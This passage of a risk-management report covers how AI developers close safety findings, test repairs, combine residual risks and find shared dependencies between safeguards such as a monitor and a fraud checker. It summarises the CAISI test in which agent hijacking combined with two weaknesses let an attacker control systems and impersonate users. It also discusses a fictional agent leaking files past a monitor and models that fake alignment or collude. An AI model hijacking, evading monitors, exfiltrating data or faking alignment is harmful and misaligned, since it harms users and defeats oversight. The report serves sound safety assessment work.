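In 2020, Chrome's engineers replaced their incomplete loop patch with a more conservative one. The new patch stopped the revived attack but introduced another security flaw, which gave attackers more ways to confuse the engine about types. The NRC's rule is that corrective actions "should not create new or different problems". In the fictional deployment, the rerouted traffic could break this rule by slowing the monitor's alerts about the other two agents.

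The risk grows when someone revises a system repeatedly. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that repair code in several rounds, separates the chance that a revision makes wrong code correct from the chance that it makes correct code wrong. Suppose each round has a 60% chance of fixing wrong code and a 10% chance of breaking correct code. After many rounds, the chance that the code is correct settles at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. More rounds will not raise it, so the agent needs a reliable way to tell when to stop.

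To look for new faults, engineers have to rerun tests that the system passed before the fix, because a test of the repaired function will rarely reveal damage to other functions. They need to choose those tests by what the fix could affect, which for finding 17 would include the time the monitor takes to raise an alert about an invoice.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the engineer sends 300 test transfers through the repaired connection and the monitor receives all of them. If the connection lost 1% of transfers, the chance of all 300 getting through would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the loss rate is below 1%. More generally, after *n* trials with no failures, the engineer can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

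A loss rate below 1% may not be good enough. If the coding agent makes 2,000 transfers a day, a 1% limit would still allow up to 20 unmonitored transfers daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a loss, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for software but also says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

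The calculation also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If all 300 files were small and the engineer sent them on a quiet afternoon, the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone sends a huge file while the monitor is busy. If the engineer sent the same file 300 times, the trials were hardly independent, and they may provide little more evidence than a single transfer. Even if engineers can do without the assumption of independence, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues, they still need tests that resemble real use.

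### Does evidence from before the fix still count?

A harder problem arises if the system fails partway through a test. After the engineers find and fix the fault, somebody has to decide how long the next test should be.

Littlewood and Wright (1997) addressed this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the software must shut the reactor down. This takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If a failure occurs, the test stops, because the regulator will not accept a system with a known fault.

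One proposal was to treat the repaired software as completely new and repeat the same test. This gives the utility no credit for earlier success, which seems cautious, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the earlier failure. A failure early in the test may mean that the developers were careless or that the system is too complex. And if the utility can repeat the test as often as it likes, the software will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. Software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand would pass about one test in a hundred.

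Their alternative keeps all the results. It starts from a uniform prior on the probability of failure, *p*. After *j* failures in *N* demands, the probability of each value of *p* is proportional to:

pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

The utility must keep testing until this formula gives at least a 99% probability that *p* is below 0.001. With no failures, that takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than in the classical calculation. One failure raises the total to 6,635, two raise it to 8,402 and three to 10,041. How many more demands are needed after a failure therefore depends on when it occurred.

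| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands needed after the fix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Each new failure moves the finish line, so testing might never end. Littlewood and Wright accept this, because some systems may never become acceptable.

A regulator might object to the last row, because the utility has just changed the software yet has to complete less than half of the original test. The rule counts the previous version's successes towards the repaired version. That is reasonable if the fix was small and altered nothing else, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that they did not allow for a fix that introduces a new and possibly serious fault. The rule is harsh in another respect, because it gives the utility no credit for removing the fault that caused the failure.

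The disagreement is about how confident the engineers are that the fix did not affect the rest of the system. A reviewer who is unsure can require the longer of the two tests, which is Littlewood and Wright's after an early failure and the full original test after a late one.

Passing either test gives the utility less assurance than it may seem to. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence as near certainty that the software meets the target, because the remaining 1% covers every failure rate from one in 1,000 up to certain failure. They suggest asking how likely the system is to survive a given period of use. With the uniform prior, the chance of no failure in the next 100 demands is about 98% after 4,602 failure-free demands and about 97% after 6,635 demands with one failure, although both results meet the original target.

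### The fix keeps working

A fully fixed flaw can return years later. Stone (2022) traced a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fully patched in 2013. They reintroduced it three years later while reorganising a large amount of code. It remained until January 2022, when they patched it again because attackers were exploiting it. No test in 2013 could have revealed this, so the developers would have had to keep the test for the original flaw and run it after every later change, which programmers call regression testing. Stone estimates that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022.

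US audit rules add a waiting period. A material weakness is a shortfall in a company's financial controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in its accounts will go unnoticed. The weakness counts as remedied only after the repaired control has operated for a sufficient period and tests have shown that it works. The length of that period depends on how often the control runs. A daily check can build up a record within weeks, while a quarterly one will have run only twice after six months.

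The same rule would suit many AI safeguards, but time alone is poor evidence for a safeguard that rarely has to act. If the fictional monitor raises one serious alert a year, three quiet months provide almost no evidence about whether the on-call employee will respond. The developer would need to stage alerts, some at night and without warning. The NRC similarly expects plant operators to set measures of success for their corrective actions and lists audits, tests and trends in plant data as ways to check them.

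### When the developer replaces the model

An AI developer may retrain or replace a model before any waiting period has ended. Reviewers can often work out which functions an edit to ordinary code affects, but retraining changes a very large number of a model's internal values at once, and nobody can reliably tell from them which behaviours have changed. A fault that training removed can return without anyone intending it, as the WebKit flaw did.

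Whether a gap stays closed when the model is replaced depends on the claim used to close it. "Traffic from the file-transfer tool reaches the monitor" is a claim about how the system is connected, so it should still hold if the new model uses the tool in the same way. "The monitor recognises harmful transfers" is partly a claim about the model. If the engineers tested the monitor on the old model's behaviour and the new model compresses its files or splits them into pieces, their results may no longer apply. "The agent no longer tries to send out confidential files" is entirely a claim about the model's behaviour, so the developer has to test it again.

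The old results may still have some value. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how far an older system's record can support claims about a replacement believed to be better. Engineers have long made such arguments for mechanical equipment, but Littlewood and colleagues say that software poses its own difficulties. A developer who relies on the old record needs separate evidence that the new model is at least as good in the respect that matters. A higher score on general benchmarks would not show that it is less likely to leak files.

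*Looping Is Not Reliability* has a stricter rule for code, counting evidence as aligned only if it comes from the state of the code that the agent is about to revise. A developer could apply a similar rule to closures by recording the model version tested and reopening the finding when that version changes or the closure expires. This makes repairs outside the model more attractive. If the system blocks any tool that lacks a working connection to the monitor, the developer does not have to show again for each new model that it will behave well without monitoring.

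## How do the remaining risks add up across a portfolio?

After a developer has closed every gap on its list and each repair has passed all five tests, most hazards will still carry some residual risk. Management then has to decide whether to accept all of it together. The obvious way to judge the total is to add up the chances of an accident from each hazard. These chances differ from the doubts in the ten-hazard example, which were about whether claims were true.

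### Forty small risks

If a portfolio has forty hazards, each with an accepted chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of causing a serious accident, the total risk is 4 in 1,000 per year, or about one accident every 250 years. Completely eliminating one hazard lowers the total to 3.9 in 1,000, a reduction of 2.5%.

In a second portfolio, one hazard has a 3 in 1,000 chance per year and the other 39 each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The engineers reduce the largest chance to 1 in 100,000 as well.

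| | Evenly spread risk | One dominant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total before the repair | 4.0 in 1,000 | 3.39 in 1,000 |
| Repair | Eliminate one hazard | Reduce the largest hazard to 1 in 100,000 |
| Total after the repair | 3.9 in 1,000 | 0.4 in 1,000 |
| Fall in the total | 2.5% | 88% |

The second repair left some of the hazard in place, but it removed about thirty times as much risk. A log that records both repairs only as "closed" would not show this difference.

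The sum is the average number of accidents to expect per year, even if a shared cause makes several accidents likely to happen together. As with the doubts, the chance of at least one accident can't be higher than the sum, and if the hazards are independent and this small, it is almost the same (3.99 in 1,000 for the first portfolio). For the sum to be right, the list has to be complete, and the figures have to be accurate and include accidents that need two hazards at once.

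Whether a total is acceptable depends on the limit for the whole portfolio. Suppose management will tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. The second portfolio meets this limit after a single repair. In the first, the engineers would have to eliminate 30 of the 40 hazards or cut the risk from each of the 40 by three quarters. Divided evenly, the limit allows each hazard a risk of 1 in 40,000, so the standard of 1 in 10,000 was four times too lax from the start.

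The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, with its limit of one in ten million per year, could have the same problem. If the model has ten dangerous capabilities and each red line allows a risk just under that limit, the total could be close to one in a million per year.

### When closing one gap closes most of the risk

The effect of a repair on the total depends on two things:

fall in the total = (the hazard's share of the total) × (the fraction of that hazard's risk that the repair removes)

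In the second portfolio, the largest hazard accounted for 88.5% of the total risk and the repair removed 99.7% of that hazard's risk, which gives the 88% reduction. Closing one gap can remove most of the total risk only if the hazard behind it accounts for more than half of that total. Even then, the repair must remove enough of the hazard's risk, which means more than five sixths for a hazard with 60% of the total.

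A hazard's share of the total risk depends on the estimates for all the others. Suppose the engineers misjudged one of the 39 small hazards, and its real chance is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Repairing the largest hazard then cuts the real total by 68%, from 4.38 to 1.39 in 1,000, which is still above management's limit. A hazard missing from the list would have the same effect. A developer who claims that one closure removed most of the risk therefore needs good evidence about the unrepaired hazards.

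### Faults that almost never cause a failure

Real risks can be very unevenly spread. Edward Adams of IBM showed this for software in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), a study of faults in nine IBM products. He assumed that each fault caused problems at random, at its own average rate, and estimated how those rates varied. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

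Adams asked whether customers should install fixes in advance, which he called preventive service, or wait until a fault caused them problems. A fix helps only by preventing problems, and it can introduce new errors. He found that most of the benefit of preventive service came from removing a small number of faults that caused problems often, and that these were found early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off leaving most newly found faults alone until they caused problems.

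For example, a hypothetical program might have two faults that each cause a failure every 5 years and 33 others that each cause one every 5,000 years. Repairing one of the two common faults prevents 0.2 failures per year. Repairing all 33 rare ones prevents 0.0066, about a thirtieth as much, and each repair could introduce a new fault. A team that repaired only the rare faults could report "33 of 35 faults closed" while leaving more than 98% of the failures in place.

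Three things limit how far this carries over to safety. First, Adams was concerned with how often faults cause problems, but a rare fault can still cause the worst one. Second, his rates describe ordinary use, whereas an attacker who knows about a rare fault can trigger it on purpose. Third, if 10,000 customers run the program around the clock, a fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running will cause one somewhere about twice a year. A single customer can sensibly ignore that fault, but the vendor cannot, because its portfolio includes all 10,000 installations.

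### Weaknesses that seem harmless apart

Adding up separate risks gives a badly wrong total when two weaknesses are dangerous only together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a case from July 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found two new security weaknesses of a conventional kind. At first they thought an attacker could not exploit them because of the product's other protections.

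After further analysis, the testers combined the two weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an attacker manipulates the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

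Anyone adding up the risks beforehand would have rated each of the two weaknesses at roughly zero, which was correct only as long as the surrounding protections held. A reviewer who rates a weakness as harmless should therefore record which protection makes it harmless, so that anyone who later finds a way past that protection knows which ratings to reconsider.

This is a single case, reported by the company that made the product, so it doesn't show how often low-rated weaknesses combine. Nobody can rule out such combinations by checking each one, because even forty findings make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that knew both conventional cybersecurity and the security of AI agents. The company also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on its safeguards against biological misuse, and found end-to-end testing of the product especially useful.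 Those tests revealed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. An end-to-end test exercises many combinations at once, including some that nobody thought to list.

### Rules that require a joint judgement

Several older fields require assessors to judge the remaining risks individually and then together, but the fields differ in what assessors must combine.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that companies must consider the "full picture". A company should not assess hazards in isolation, over only a slice of time, or one location at a time when the risk runs across a whole system. For example, a weekly risk of 2 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a year.

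Slicing also distorts ALARP judgements, in which a company may reject a safety measure only if its cost is out of all proportion to the gain. Suppose a detector costs £200,000 and would prevent harm worth £10,000 from each of 40 hazards. If the company assesses each hazard separately, the detector costs 20 times what it saves, so the company could reject it each time, even though it would save £400,000 in total, twice its cost.

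HSE also wants companies to look at individual locations, because a measure that costs too much everywhere may be worthwhile at the most dangerous sites. If a measure moves risk from one group to another, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE requires the company to subtract the new risk to the public from the benefit to its workers. If a measure instead creates a different hazard, the company must control that hazard separately, and should drop the measure if the new risk would be greater than the old one even when both are properly controlled.

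ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, makes the joint judgement a separate step. The manufacturer first evaluates each residual risk and checks whether the safeguards create new risks, then evaluates the overall residual risk. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that by this point the manufacturer has accepted every individual risk, but several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly large one. This can happen, for example, when the manufacturer relies on a single safeguard to control two independent risks at the same time.

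Some manufacturers seem to skip this step. In *ISO 14971 Clause 7*, a post on a practitioners' forum about an earlier edition of the standard, Lazzara wrote that some firms conclude that the overall risk is acceptable if every risk is within the limit for individual risks. He pointed out that the standard also requires firms to judge the overall risk against criteria in their risk management plans. He also asked other readers what those criteria might be, which suggests that firms had trouble finding any. This is one practitioner's impression, but the forty-hazard example shows what is wrong with the shortcut.

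The nuclear industry turns the joint judgement into a project of its own. IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency also known as SSG-25, recommends a comprehensive review of each plant about every ten years. Reviewers examine 14 "safety factors", such as procedures, human factors and emergency planning. When all the separate reviews are complete, a team with mixed expertise carries out a global assessment. Some of its members come from the separate reviews and others must be independent of them. The team has to:

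- consider all the findings, including strengths, and look for overlaps and omissions between the reviews;
- review the combined effects of weaknesses that are acceptable individually;
- decide which improvements are reasonable and practicable, including ones that only make sense when several reviews are read together;
- justify running the plant in the meantime, and in the long term if some weaknesses will remain.

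If a risk is unacceptable, the operator should halt the relevant operations until it has made the change or put adequate interim measures in place. The IAEA's draft revision of the guide adds that a set of related weaknesses can point to a deficiency in the whole system that no single review found. Eskom (2025) followed the same order for Koeberg, a nuclear plant in South Africa. It consolidated the findings of the separate reviews and then analysed the interfaces between them against fundamental safety principles.

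Financial auditors have the clearest rule about which weaknesses to combine. Open Exam Prep's study guide *22.4 Control Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses* says auditors evaluate deficiencies individually, then in combination when they affect the same account or assertion (a specific claim in the accounts, such as "these sales took place"). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) issues *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's financial controls. Its definition of a material weakness includes "a combination of deficiencies", as quoted in CFGI's *CFO’s Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*.

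Suppose a clerk can enter a sale without approval, nobody compares invoices with deliveries, and the monthly review skips small amounts. Each deficiency might be minor if the other two controls worked. Together they let someone record small fake sales for years. The auditor has to estimate how large an error could become, so a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no significant error.

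Reviewers can apply the same rule to a safety case by grouping findings by the claim they affect. If forty findings fall evenly under eight claims, there are 80 pairs to examine within the groups instead of 780 in total. But this method misses combinations across groups. In the ChatGPT Agent case, a reviewer might easily have put the conventional weaknesses under one claim and the agent's susceptibility to manipulation under another.

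Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a developer that signs the Code sets acceptance criteria for each "systemic" risk it identifies, usually as tiers of model capability. It must then explain how these criteria ensure that each risk, and also the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. But the Code does not prescribe a method for combining the criteria, so a developer could still make the inference that Lazzara described among medical device firms. More broadly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

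| Rule | What the assessor judges together | What the assessor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HSE guidance | Hazards, periods and locations across the whole system | Compare the full benefit of a measure with its full cost |
| ISO 14971 | All residual risks of one medical device | Evaluate the overall risk after accepting each risk separately |
| IAEA guide | Strengths and weaknesses from 14 reviews of one plant | Review combined effects and justify continued operation |
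| PCAOB AS 2201 | Deficiencies that affect the same account or assertion | Decide whether together they amount to a material weakness |
| EU Code of Practice | The systemic risks of one AI model | Explain why each risk and the overall risk are acceptable |

### When the harms have no common unit

The forty-hazard sum works because every hazard leads to the same kind of accident. A leaked file, a mistaken payment and a death have no common unit, so the sum of their probabilities is hard to interpret. Even adding up deaths is not straightforward. HSE believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and it wants companies to reflect this when they weigh costs against risks.

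This is a good objection to a single total, but it does not justify going back to judging one hazard at a time. The simplest alternative is to keep a separate total, with its own limit, for each kind of harm. The fictional developer could add up the risks of its three agents leaking confidential files, and separately the risks of them losing money. Management would see both totals but would still have to weigh one against the other.

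Assessors can also judge the safeguards instead of the probabilities. The IAEA guide accepts numerical estimates for setting priorities and comparing options but rejects any decision based on them alone, on the grounds that such decisions are neither robust nor reliable. The global assessment team also checks whether the plant can still perform its three fundamental safety functions (controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and containing radioactive material) and whether it still has several layers of protection in case one fails. A team can make these checks without comparing a cracked pipe with a badly written procedure on a single scale.

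This approach lets a strength make up for a weakness. In the IAEA's example, operators with good procedures may compensate for the lack of automatic protection against a slow and very improbable reactor fault. The danger is that an assessor will count the same strength several times. If the same two operators compensate for five weaknesses, the assessor has to check whether they could deal with all five at once.

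Qualitative judgements are also harder to check than sums, and a team that wants to keep a plant running can usually find a strength to set against each weakness. Under the IAEA guide, the operator should choose its method for ranking improvements before the assessment begins, which limits this somewhat. For weaknesses with no direct link to a safety function, the IAEA's draft revision recommends general criteria for judging how far a process has deteriorated, with results balanced against those for equipment.

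Sometimes unlike findings do share a unit, though it may not be probability. Suppose the fictional developer has three accepted findings about the agent that pays invoices:

- Since the engineer rerouted the coding agent's traffic, the monitor's alerts arrive up to 6 minutes late, and the limit is 10.
- The on-call employee responds within 10 minutes at night, and the limit is 15.
- The bank can cancel a payment only in the first 15 minutes, which the finance team considers normal.

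Each finding is within its own limit, but together they mean that the employee may respond 16 minutes after a fraudulent payment, when the bank can no longer cancel it. A reviewer can see this without estimating a probability, but only by reading the three findings side by side. The cheapest repair may be to hold every large payment for half an hour, which none of the three owners would have had a reason to suggest.

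## How do shared dependencies connect gaps that were closed separately?

Suppose the fictional developer has two safeguards against fraudulent invoices. The monitor alerts the on-call employee to suspicious payments, and a new payment checker can hold a payment before it reaches the bank. Reviewers found that both the monitor (finding 23) and the checker (finding 31) missed too many frauds. The engineers improved each safeguard until it missed only 1% of the frauds in a test, then closed both findings. A fraud now succeeds only if both safeguards miss it, so management multiplies 1% by 1% and records a risk of 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

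This multiplication is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. But both safeguards use the same AI model to identify suspicious payments, so an invoice that gets past one will probably get past the other. Management's figure could therefore be far too low even if the engineers were right about each safeguard separately.

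### Why the shared part dominates

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen point out that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, or having extra safeguards in case one fails.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta factor, β. This is the probability that when one safeguard fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Suppose two similar safeguards each fail with probability *p*. Shared causes account for βp of this, and the remaining (1 − β)p is independent. Then:

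P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If *p* is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times management's 0.0001.

| Change to the safeguards | Shared part | Independent part | Total | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.00108 | |
| Halve the monitor's independent failures | 0.001 | 0.000041 | 0.00104 | 3.7% |
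| Add a third safeguard with the same shared causes | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 7.4% |
| Halve the failures from shared causes | 0.0005 | 0.000081 | 0.00058 | 46% |

Shared causes account for more than 92% of the total, so eliminating all the monitor's independent failures would remove less than 8%. Halving them would still look impressive in the hazard log, because the monitor's own miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.55%.

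The value of β is hard to know. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. With *p* at 0.01, a joint failure is then about 8 to 40 times as likely as under independence. The paper also gives the example of a system that works as long as two of its three components do, and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component can have a failure probability of up to 1.8% if the components fail independently, but it has to be below about 0.5% with realistic common causes.

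Littlewood warns that β may change as the safeguards improve. Suppose the engineers cut both safeguards' independent failures to a tenth but leave the shared causes unchanged. Each safeguard then misses 0.19% of frauds, and more than half of those misses are shared, so β has risen from 0.1 to 0.53. If management keeps using 0.1, its estimate of the joint risk will be about five times too low. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether the usual ways of improving reliability reduce shared failures as much as independent ones.

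### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The developer might respond by asking a separate team to write a second checker from scratch. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The high cost kept the method mostly within safety-critical industries. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce.

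In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

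Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was correct in 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened in about 126. In two of the cases, eight versions failed at once.

In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the chance of even one joint failure would have been about one in four. But version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8.

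About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others.

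Quite different faults can also cause programs to fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) presented a formal model to explain these failures and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent them.

### Was the experiment fair?

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the method properly. They said the student programmers in the experiment had followed a casual process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the program was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

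In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that the programmers had already tested their own work, and that the 200 tests only screened the versions for the experiment. With an average failure rate of 0.0007, their programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published comparable figures. A later UCLA study had found only one pair of identical faults among 82 removed before acceptance, but had not tested whether the programs failed together. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

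Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so a replication is better evidence than their reply. According to the reply, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities. This study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

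Using students is a more serious limitation. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which professionals built a two-version system to commercial standards. The second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. The system relied on a separate check to detect each failure, so the remaining 30% were not necessarily joint failures.

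Diversity still reduced failures considerably in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by much less than independence would predict. Single versions failed on average in 70 cases in 100,000, while systems of three versions that voted on the answer failed in about 4. Multiplying the failure rates as if the versions were independent would have predicted only about 0.1.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

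Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when nobody copied anything. They define the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. For two separately written programs:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + (variance of difficulty)

The first term is the result that independence would give. The variance, which is never negative, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if every input that can occur in use is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in a real task.

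Suppose 1% of fraudulent invoices are hard to recognise. A typical checker misses half of the hard ones and none of the others, so it misses 0.5% of all frauds. Two such checkers, built separately, would both miss 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%, of all frauds. If their misses were independent, that figure would be 0.0025%, a hundred times lower. If the first checker misses a fraudulent invoice, the invoice must be a hard one, so the second has a 50% chance of missing it too.

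A developer can try to make different cases hard for each safeguard by deliberately building the safeguards in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this by replacing the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two safeguards' difficulties. The covariance is negative if cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be easy for the other. In theory, the pair would then fail together less often than independent safeguards would.

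In the invoice example, suppose each checker still misses half of its own hardest 1% of frauds. The result depends on how much the two sets of hard invoices overlap:

| Share of hard invoices in common | Chance that both checkers miss a fraud |
|---|---|
| All | 0.25% |
| One fifth | 0.05% |
| One hundredth (equivalent to independence) | 0.0025% |
| None | 0% |

A second AI model might have trouble with many of the same well-forged invoices. An employee who phones the supplier on a number already on file would run into different problems, such as a supplier who doesn't answer.

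Littlewood, Popov and Strigini think that difficulties will usually have something in common. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they require positive evidence even for claiming that the correlation is low. They also point out that a second safeguard can be so unreliable that being different from the first does not make up for it.

Repairs can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If the fictional developer uses the same collection of past frauds to improve both safeguards, it may remove the weaknesses that differ between them and leave the ones they share, which are failures to catch frauds unlike any in the collection.

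### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI models behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still one in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

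To see which techniques might fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven real or proposed ones:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's judgements, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model under a weaker supervisor.
- Debate trains AI systems to argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.
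- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty.
- Iterated distillation and amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

The analysis covers seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to spend the money or accept the loss of performance that it requires. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it is aligned. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new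 situations.

The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of these weaknesses, all except cost and collusion. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the standard training process that all three use. They consider every technique except Scientist AI vulnerable to the last condition. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, while representation engineering does not depend on judges or on AI systems refusing to collude. But Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

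They call this an exploratory theoretical analysis, and they did not measure how often techniques fail together. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Readers can use their comparison to find possible shared causes to investigate, but not to estimate β.

### Dependencies in the system, the argument and the organisation

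A shared dependency is anything on which several safeguards or claims rely. Many are parts of the system, such as a monitor that serves three agents, a credential that gives access to several safeguards, or a base model used in two products. If the part fails, the safeguards may fail with it, though even identical copies of software don't always fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same program. The second copy kept the system working through 82% of software failures, because many faults caused failures only in a particular internal state and the two copies were rarely in the same state.

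Other dependencies are in the argument. The fictional developer closed findings 23 and 31 using the same 500 recorded frauds. If those frauds were unusually crude, both 1% figures lose their support, even though both safeguards may work well. The overlapping evaluations in a Google DeepMind safety case are a real example of claims that share evidence. A diagram of the system would not show this kind of dependency, because the test data is not part of the system.

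An organisation can create dependencies too, for example when the same team builds and checks a safeguard. A wrong belief about how fraudsters behave could then affect both the design and the tests. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight versions of a program in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

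However, separating teams can restrict useful communication. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 aircraft because keeping them separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. A developer could let both groups discuss the requirements freely but have an outsider choose the test cases.

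### Building a dependency matrix

A team can look for shared dependencies in five steps:

1. List what each safeguard needs in order to work and what each closed claim needs in order to be true, including data, assumptions and people.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each dependency and a column for each closure.
3. Mark every row that affects more than one closure, after merging rows that describe the same thing under different names. For example, two suppliers' products may use the same base model.
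4. For each marked row, ask what would happen if the component failed or the assumption were false.
5. Reopen the closures that relied on it in a way that no longer holds.

The fictional developer's matrix might include these rows:

| Dependency | Type | Finding 17: traffic reaches the monitor | Finding 23: monitor recognises fraud | Finding 31: checker recognises fraud | If it fails or is false |
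|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer tool's connection | System | Yes | | | The monitor can't see that tool's traffic |
| Base model that judges payments | System | | Yes | Yes | Both safeguards may miss the same fraud |
| Administrator's credential | System | Yes | Yes | Yes | An intruder could switch off both safeguards |
| 500 recorded frauds | Argument | | Yes | Yes | Both miss rates lose their support |
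| Team that built and tested both safeguards | Organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | One mistaken belief could affect every test |

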